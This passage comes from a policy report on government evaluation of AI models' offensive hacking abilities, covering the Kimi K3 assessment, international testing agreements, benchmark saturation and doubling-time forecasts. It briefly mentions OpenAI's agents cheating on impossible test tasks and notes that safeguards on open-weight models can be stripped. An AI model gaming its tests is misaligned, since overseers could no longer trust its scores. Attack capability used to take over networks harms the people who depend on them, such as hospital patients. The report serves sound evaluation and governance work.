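| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that let the model run its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of ten attempts, with the usual limit of 100 million tokens. The best American models completed it in six or seven.

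The institutes' charts show 95% confidence intervals as error bars, but the text doesn't give the figures. By the Wilson formula, one success in ten attempts gives an interval of about 2% to 40% for the true success rate. If that result were from the hospital network, it would be too imprecise to tell whether Kimi K3 was above the 7% threshold. Seven successes in ten give an interval of about 40% to 89%, so the gap from the strongest American model is probably real.

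With so few attempts, two laboratories can also get different results by chance, which could lead governments to announce opposite conclusions about whether the model can take over a network. The average number of steps completed is better for comparing results because it includes progress made in failed attempts.

The institutes also combined results into an overall cyber rating, using a method inspired by exam design that accounts for each task's difficulty. Every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half of a set of tasks, or odds of 1 to 1, a model rated 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve about 91%. Kimi K3's rating is less certain than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone, while the others also cover different hacking skills.

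UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary and list several limits. The way Kimi K3 was hosted restricted which tests they could run. The usual caveats about defenders and alerts apply, and The Last Ones was also deliberately built with a route to the goal. The testers disabled the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal would therefore be choosing between Kimi K3, which is weaker but helps, and a stronger American model that may refuse.

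The main finding, that Kimi K3 is "significantly below" the frontier, is accurate but could be falsely reassuring. On average, Kimi K3 got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.6 had in earlier British tests, and unlike Opus 4.6, it finished once. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access, as a gang targeting a hospital with a stolen password could do.

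The assessment is only a partial success as a trial of a common method. Two governments agreed on the tests, the token limit and the wording of the conclusions within a week of the model's release. But they published one set of scores, so readers can't tell whether the two laboratories would have got the same result separately. They also reported the leading American models' scores as an average, which another country can't check by testing any one of those models. In the next joint assessment, each institute could run the same tests independently and publish its own scores for each named model.

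### Why open-weight models escape the usual tests

Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by July 27, four days after the assessment came out. Neither institute could have delayed this. The American framework for testing before release leaves out open-weight models, and it could not compel a Chinese company anyway. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence, and outsiders can now run the model on their own computers.

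An open-weight model cannot be recalled after release, and users can remove its safeguards or train it further on hacking. A score from release day may therefore understate what the model can eventually do. Before the weights are released, testers should assess the model without safeguards, with good tools and some extra training.

If the developer won't cooperate, the best substitute is a forecast. The Decoder reports that UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. If a closed model crosses the hospital threshold in January, a downloadable model would probably cross it between May and August. Governments could use that time to help hospitals install updates and protect their backups. The forecast is rough because the gap has already changed once and a single strong release could shorten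 it again.

Safeguards on closed models may affect how fast other models catch up. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that such training could explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at general tasks, since Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests. That is plausible, but the test scores can't show how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

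Websites that distribute open-weight models can also apply standards to them. A site could ask for a test report before it lists a powerful model, and show users which test, version and token budget the developer used. A developer could still publish the weights elsewhere, but many companies would probably prefer to download a model that came with a report.

### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

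Governments made their broadest promises about shared testing on November 9, 2026, at a meeting that President Macron of France hosted. The text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains four commitments that matter here:

- The signatories will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and particular attention to cyber misuse, among other dangers.
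- They will publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository.
- They will ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities have written or recognised, with independent outside evaluation.
- Developers will support tests by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

The second promise could help hacking tests the most, because a common format would let readers see whether two laboratories had used different token budgets. But the text doesn't define "non-sensitive", and a security agency could decide that every finding about hacking is sensitive. The signatories could prevent this by listing the facts they will always publish, such as the model version, token budget, number of attempts and success rate.

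Lists of signatories differ because the declaration stayed open for signing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies. The Dutch version names nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face are on both lists. Hugging Face distributes open-weight models and could try out the listing rule.

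Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Only four of the testing network's ten members are on the Dutch list. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. It is right about thresholds, because the text sets no shared limit on risk and no deadline. Developers only "acknowledge" the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models.

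Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on UN members to develop a wider framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. He said countries needed credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported.

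Guterres also wanted comparable evaluations, common terms and a stronger ability in each country to check that AI systems work safely in local conditions, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report from Xinhua. Local checks matter for countries outside the testing network. A hospital in Barbados may run older software than British testers use in the networks they build, so a British result could understate the danger to the hospital.

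The UN proposal is a request to start talks and has no signatories, so it commits nobody to anything. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to pursue it.

The G20 may offer a quicker route to agreement, since both the United States and China belong to it. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and has proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would include independent safety checks and incident reports. Other governments have not agreed to it, but UK AISI is due to set out standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

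### Chinese testing standards

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second version in 2025. Both versions list the use of AI in cyberattacks as a risk. The framework is a guide to managing risk and does not set a passing score for tests of hacking skills.

A closer match is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI published in July 2025. It covers cyber offence and sets "yellow lines" as early warnings below "red lines" that no model should cross, similar to the tiers that some American companies use. In the laboratory's tests that month, no model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, but those results are too old to show where Kimi K3 would fall. Chinese and American testers could score the same few models against each other's lines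 to see where they disagree.

### Accepting foreign results without sharing secrets

Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's test results instead of repeating the tests. Britain and Canada moved towards this in October 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they promise to work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of appropriate security practices, and explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. The partnership does not yet oblige either country to accept the other's scores.

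Under the same agreement, sensitive reports are shared through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This protects secrets, but France, Japan and Kenya belong to the testing network without belonging to the alliance, so they could be asked to trust a verdict without seeing the evidence. They would have good reason to hesitate if the verdict came from the NSA, which wants powerful models for its own work.

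Agencies still have good reason to keep the tasks themselves secret. In a piece that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for publishing an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding sensitive material such as cyber datasets. A foreign laboratory could then judge the testing method but could not repeat the test.

Ordinary product security offers a precedent. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, about 30 countries recognise one another's certificates for products such as firewalls, but automatic recognition generally stops at the less demanding levels. A similar split for hacking tests could work as follows:

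1. Every laboratory runs the same open-weight model on a shared range, with the same tools and token budget, and publishes the result of 50 attempts.
2. Laboratories with similar results accept one another's scores on the shared tests. If the model's true success rate is 20%, chance alone will usually keep two laboratories within about 16 percentage points of each other. A larger gap probably means that they ran the test differently.
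3. Each country keeps its secret tests, and tells the others only whether a model crossed the threshold and under what conditions.
4. A country that rejects a shared result gives its reasons in writing and repeats the test.

An open-weight model suits the first step because every laboratory can keep an identical copy, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed one. Using an open-weight model would also let American and Chinese testers compare their methods without exchanging secrets. ExploitBench is public and anyone can download Kimi K3, so a laboratory in Shanghai could run the test on that model and see whether it also gets about 32%.

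## Keeping the standard valid as models improve

Laboratories in London and Shanghai could agree on a common hacking test in 2027 and find a year later that every new model completes it. Whoever maintains the standard needs to know how fast models are improving and be able to replace a test that has become too easy without renegotiating the rest of it.

### How fast hacking ability is growing

UK AISI tracks growth in models' hacking skills with "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, here 80%, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The institute fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date to estimate how long time horizons take to double.

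In November 2025, UK AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and the institute could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth. No newer doubling time seems to have appeared by early December. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

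The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. METR's results for software engineering, a broader but related skill, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over roughly the same period.

The estimates for the newest models are much less reliable. The longest task in the British suite takes an expert 12 hours, and the institute has few human timings for the six longest tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of those six, so the institute can't tell from this suite how long a task must be before they start failing. Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate a time horizon.

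That limit probably also makes growth look slower than it is. UK AISI saw 60% faster progress at its higher budget. If that held for the whole period since late 2024, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

### How quickly tests wear out

A benchmark reaches saturation when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Axios quotes, warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". The warning covers AI tests in general, but hacking tests fit it well:

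| Test | Starting point | Solved | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Published in August 2024 | Mythos Preview completed every task in April 2026 | 20 months |
| ExploitBench | Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of 41 flaws in May 2026 | GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in September 2026 | 4 months |
| Zero Energy | UK AISI finished five months of building in 2026 | Both Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it | None |

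David Slater, co-founder of the testing company Armadin, told Axios that the company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by the last quarter of 2025 it considered those benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin had given its agents extra training and help from human experts, so the same models would not necessarily have done as well on their own. Newer benchmarks also stayed useful a little longer than he implied. In May 2026, ExploitBench still showed large differences between the leading models.

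Some tests still leave room for higher scores. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. The odds of success rose nearly fourfold, from 0.37 to 1.44. Another increase in the odds by the same factor would bring the score to about 85%, so this benchmark may remain useful for only one or two more generations of models.

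### The arithmetic of a slow committee

A time horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. If d is four months, which is close to METR's figure and slightly shorter than UK AISI's, the time horizon doubles nine times during a three-year standards process and grows by a factor of 2⁹ = 512. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to write the classified benchmark, which is long enough for half a doubling, or growth by a factor of 1.4.

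Suppose that when both groups start work, the best model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human expert 4 hours. That task length rises to about 5.7 hours by the time the agencies finish, and to 2,048 hours, or about a year of full-time work, by the time the committee finishes.

The same formula estimates how long a test will stay useful. Suppose its hardest task takes an expert 32 hours, and the best model succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert 4 hours. Models would have to improve eightfold to succeed half the time on the hardest task. That is three doublings, or about a year. If a committee chose this test on its first day, the test would be obsolete two years before the committee published it.

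| Doubling time | Growth in 60 days | Growth in three years | Life of the 32-hour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.2 times | 23 times | 24 months |
| 4.7 months | 1.3 times | 202 times | 14 months |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 512 times | 12 months |
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 4,096 times | 9 months |

The three-year column is the least reliable because small errors in the doubling time compound. Growth over three years is 147 times if the doubling time is 5.0 months and 440 times if it is 4.1. The calculation also assumes that growth stays exponential for tasks far longer than anyone has measured. Nobody has timed an expert on a 2,000-hour hacking task, and models might get stuck on something that shorter tasks never require.

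A change in the token budget can immediately change the estimate of how long a test will stay valid. When UK AISI used a larger budget, its result rose from about 2 hours to 14, which equals 2.8 doublings, or 11 months of progress at the four-month rate. A 32-hour test with a year left at the smaller budget could have about a month left at the larger one.

When a test saturates also depends on the success rate required. A model that solves the hardest task half the time can still improve, so the test is not yet saturated. If the same model succeeds 80% of the time only on 1-hour tasks, the task length it can handle at that rate must double five times to reach 32 hours, which takes 20 months at four months per doubling.

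Task length is also a poor measure of harm. A model that can complete tasks 512 times as long won't do 512 times as much damage. Once a model can reliably take over a hospital's backup server, the ability to work for another thousand hours adds little to what a gang attacking the hospital can do.

### When a saturated test still works

A standard with one threshold can stay valid even after models reach the top score on its test. Suppose every new model takes over the simulated hospital network in every run. The test can no longer rank the models, but it was written to show whether a model needs the safeguards, and it still does, because every one of them is clearly above the 7% threshold.

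Saturation does more harm to a standard with several tiers. If models solve the top tier's test as easily as the test for the tier below, developers get no warning before the next dangerous step. Testers can sometimes keep a solved test useful by scoring effort as well as success. On Zero Energy, for example, the newer Astra model's median cost was about 60% lower than the older one's. Slater also wants benchmarks to measure how much effort or money an attack takes. For the hospital gang, a 60% fall in the cost of an attack could matter more than a rise of a few points in the success rate.

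A low score on an outdated test is more dangerous than a perfect score. The hospital threshold specifies a network that lacks the last month's updates. If testers built the network in January 2027 and never changed it, by December it would no longer resemble the hospitals that the gang attacks. A model that would score 12% on a current network could score 3% on the old one, and the developer would then release it without safeguards.

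### Fixed procedures with replaceable tasks

One remedy is to put the procedure in the standard and keep the tasks in a separate list that a smaller group can update. The standard would set the threat model, token budget, scoring rule and kind of network, while the list would specify which software runs on the network's 40 machines in a given month.

Rebuilding ExploitBench with recent browser flaws made it useful again without a new design. Astra's score came back down to 39% on the rebuilt version, which OpenAI used.

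The main drawback is that scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. Testers can link two versions by running the same older model on both. If the model solves 60% of the old tasks and 40% of the new ones, its odds of success fall from 1.5 to 0.67, a factor of 2.25. Dividing the odds for the 7% threshold by the same factor gives a threshold of about 3.2% on the new tasks. This adjustment assumes that every model's odds fall by the same factor and that the older model had not learned the old answers in training. Using several older models would make the adjustment more reliable.

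Whether to adjust the threshold depends on why the tasks became harder. If testers happened to pick more difficult flaws, they should adjust it. If hospitals have improved their security, the threshold should stay at 7%, because the gang now faces harder networks too.

NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework specifies only a four-stage method for building assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Such a method should go out of date slowly, but a shared threshold also requires a common list of tasks.

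A formal standards body could approve the procedure and leave the task list to a testing institute. NIST's zero drafts would be a natural starting point, since NIST revises them in public before submitting them to a standards body. The institute could make the standard stricter or more lenient through its choice of tasks, so it should have to publish the scores of the linking models each time it changes the list.

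### Private task pools

Another remedy is to keep the tasks private so that they stay out of training data. NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation programme takes this approach, according to the plan it published on July 24 (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations supply a dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models in a closed environment and publishes each score and its uncertainty on a leaderboard. Organisations have a reason to contribute data because they learn how the leading models perform on their own problem.

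The programme does not yet cover hacking. NIST's *FAQs* list quantum dots, genomics data and video events as the first subjects. The programme launched with three tests and results from one model, and will expand in four phases with no fixed dates. NIST warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks while the collection is small.

A cyber version could ask hospitals, banks and water companies for descriptions of their networks, and build test ranges from them without revealing which organizations supplied them. NIST treats submitted data as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government material that is not secret. That protection would probably be enough for a copy of an ordinary hospital network, but a list of unknown flaws in widely used software would need stronger protection.

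When a task pool is private, outsiders can't check the tasks for mistakes, such as the router fault in Zero Energy or the impossible tasks that led OpenAI's agents to cheat. A testing centre could let a few independent reviewers see the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. Private tasks can also leak during testing. If testers reach a closed model through the developer's servers, the developer receives the tasks, and only a contract stops it from keeping them.

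Using each task only once would be safest, but very expensive. If a centre had 60 private networks, used five for each model and tested two models a month, which is roughly CAISI's pace, it would run out in six months. Complex ranges take too long to build to replace that often. A centre could use small, cheap networks once each and reuse the large ones until it found signs of a leak.

Privacy doesn't slow real progress either. Zero Energy was new to the Astra models, and they solved it anyway.

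### Headroom rules

A headroom rule requires a test to be much harder than the best current model can manage on the day it takes effect. Drafters can calculate the necessary difficulty by turning the earlier formula around:

length of hardest task = current time horizon × 2^(intended life ÷ doubling time)

If models now have a time horizon of 4 hours and it doubles every four months, the hardest task in a test meant to last 24 months has to take an expert 4 × 2⁶ = 256 hours, or more than six working weeks. Timing three experts on that task would take 768 hours and cost about $115,000 at $150 an hour. This helps explain why UK AISI has so few human timings for its longest tasks.

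FrontierCyber has headroom even without such timings, since neither Sol nor Astra solved an Elite challenge. But because the challenges have no planted flaws, some Elite ones may have no solution. If all of them were impossible, the Elite band would never saturate, but it would also provide no warning as models improved.

Planting an attack route guarantees that a solution exists, but it makes the test less realistic. A standard could include planted routes of increasing difficulty to measure progress, and a few targets without planted routes to see whether that progress carries over to real products.

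### Revision triggers and expiry dates

A revision trigger is an event that requires the standard's owner to review a test. Triggers might include a model solving more than half of the hardest tasks, testers finding a leaked answer, or a new estimate of the doubling time differing from the old one by more than a quarter. UK AISI's revision of its estimate from 8 months to 4.7 would have met the last condition.

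The institute already revises its tests in response to problems, though without a published rule. After the router mistake in Zero Energy, the next version will test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it, according to Thesis9. The two scores will show whether a model is better at breaking in or at moving around afterwards. Rerunning the Astra models on the new version would show how much the mistake had helped them.

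Chance alone can trigger a review. Suppose a review starts when a model completes a range in at least five of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% will do that about 15% of the time. Testers could avoid a needless review by running another 20 attempts first, which takes little work compared with building a new range. The review also needs a deadline, say 60 days, or the owner can start it and never finish.

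Expiry dates guard against owners who ignore the triggers. ISO normally reviews a published standard after five years. With a four-month doubling time, five years allows 15 doublings, or growth by a factor of more than 32,000. For hacking tests, 12 months is a more sensible limit, and the 32-hour test above would only just last that long.

If a standard has an expiry date, its owner may fail to replace it in time, leaving no valid test in force. This would give developers that dislike the next version a reason to delay it. A standard could avoid this by letting only favourable results expire. After the date, a developer could no longer use a low score on the old test to justify a release, but a score above the threshold would still require safeguards.

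Individual results should expire too. One product name can cover versions with different abilities, as it did with Mythos Preview, and better tools and larger token budgets can make an unchanged model more dangerous. A developer could repeat the main test every six months while it offers the model.

### Whether anyone can plan for the next model

NIST's Victoria Pillitteri acknowledged in May that the institute's guidance on securing AI systems can't keep pace with AI. Tests of hacking ability probably go out of date even faster. Her group is responding by publishing its guidelines one after another as drafts, so that organisations can start using them while NIST learns from the early versions, according to Washington Technology. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries similarly warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", according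 to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress in June that the latest models' hacking abilities should not have surprised anyone. His best evidence is a forecast from early 2025, in which Govind Pimpale and three colleagues predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models of early 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos scored 93%.

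That is a good forecast, but the success rates understate its error. The forecast implied that the best model would fail 13% of the tasks, and Mythos Preview failed 7%, about half as many. The benchmark also measures software engineering rather than hacking, and Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in hacking.

Meserole also points to a steady rise in the number of real flaws found: one in SQLite in 2024, 15 by the Berkeley team in late spring 2025, and roughly 20 by Google's Big Sleep agent by that August. These teams searched different software with different resources, so their totals can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but they support his main point that anyone following the field could see where it was heading.

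UK AISI was surprised by how quickly models beat Zero Energy, which shows that even specialists can misjudge how fast models will improve. The institute also estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but warned that the estimate was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Forecasts can still improve a standard if testers record them before each test and publish how wrong they were. Suppose a laboratory predicts that the next model will complete a range in 20–40% of runs, and the model completes it in 90%. An error that large could trigger a review, even if the range is not yet saturated. The drawback is mostly embarrassment, though a laboratory might widen its predictions to avoid it. Scoring rules that penalise vague forecasts would discourage this.

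Meserole's confidence is reasonable over one year and Pillitteri's pessimism over three. If the doubling time is between three and eight months, models' time horizons will grow between 3 and 16 times in a year, but between 23 and 4,096 times in three years. Drafters can prepare for the one-year range by reviewing the tests annually and starting each year with tasks hard enough to allow for four doublings. With today's 4-hour time horizon, the hardest task would need to take an expert 64 hours.
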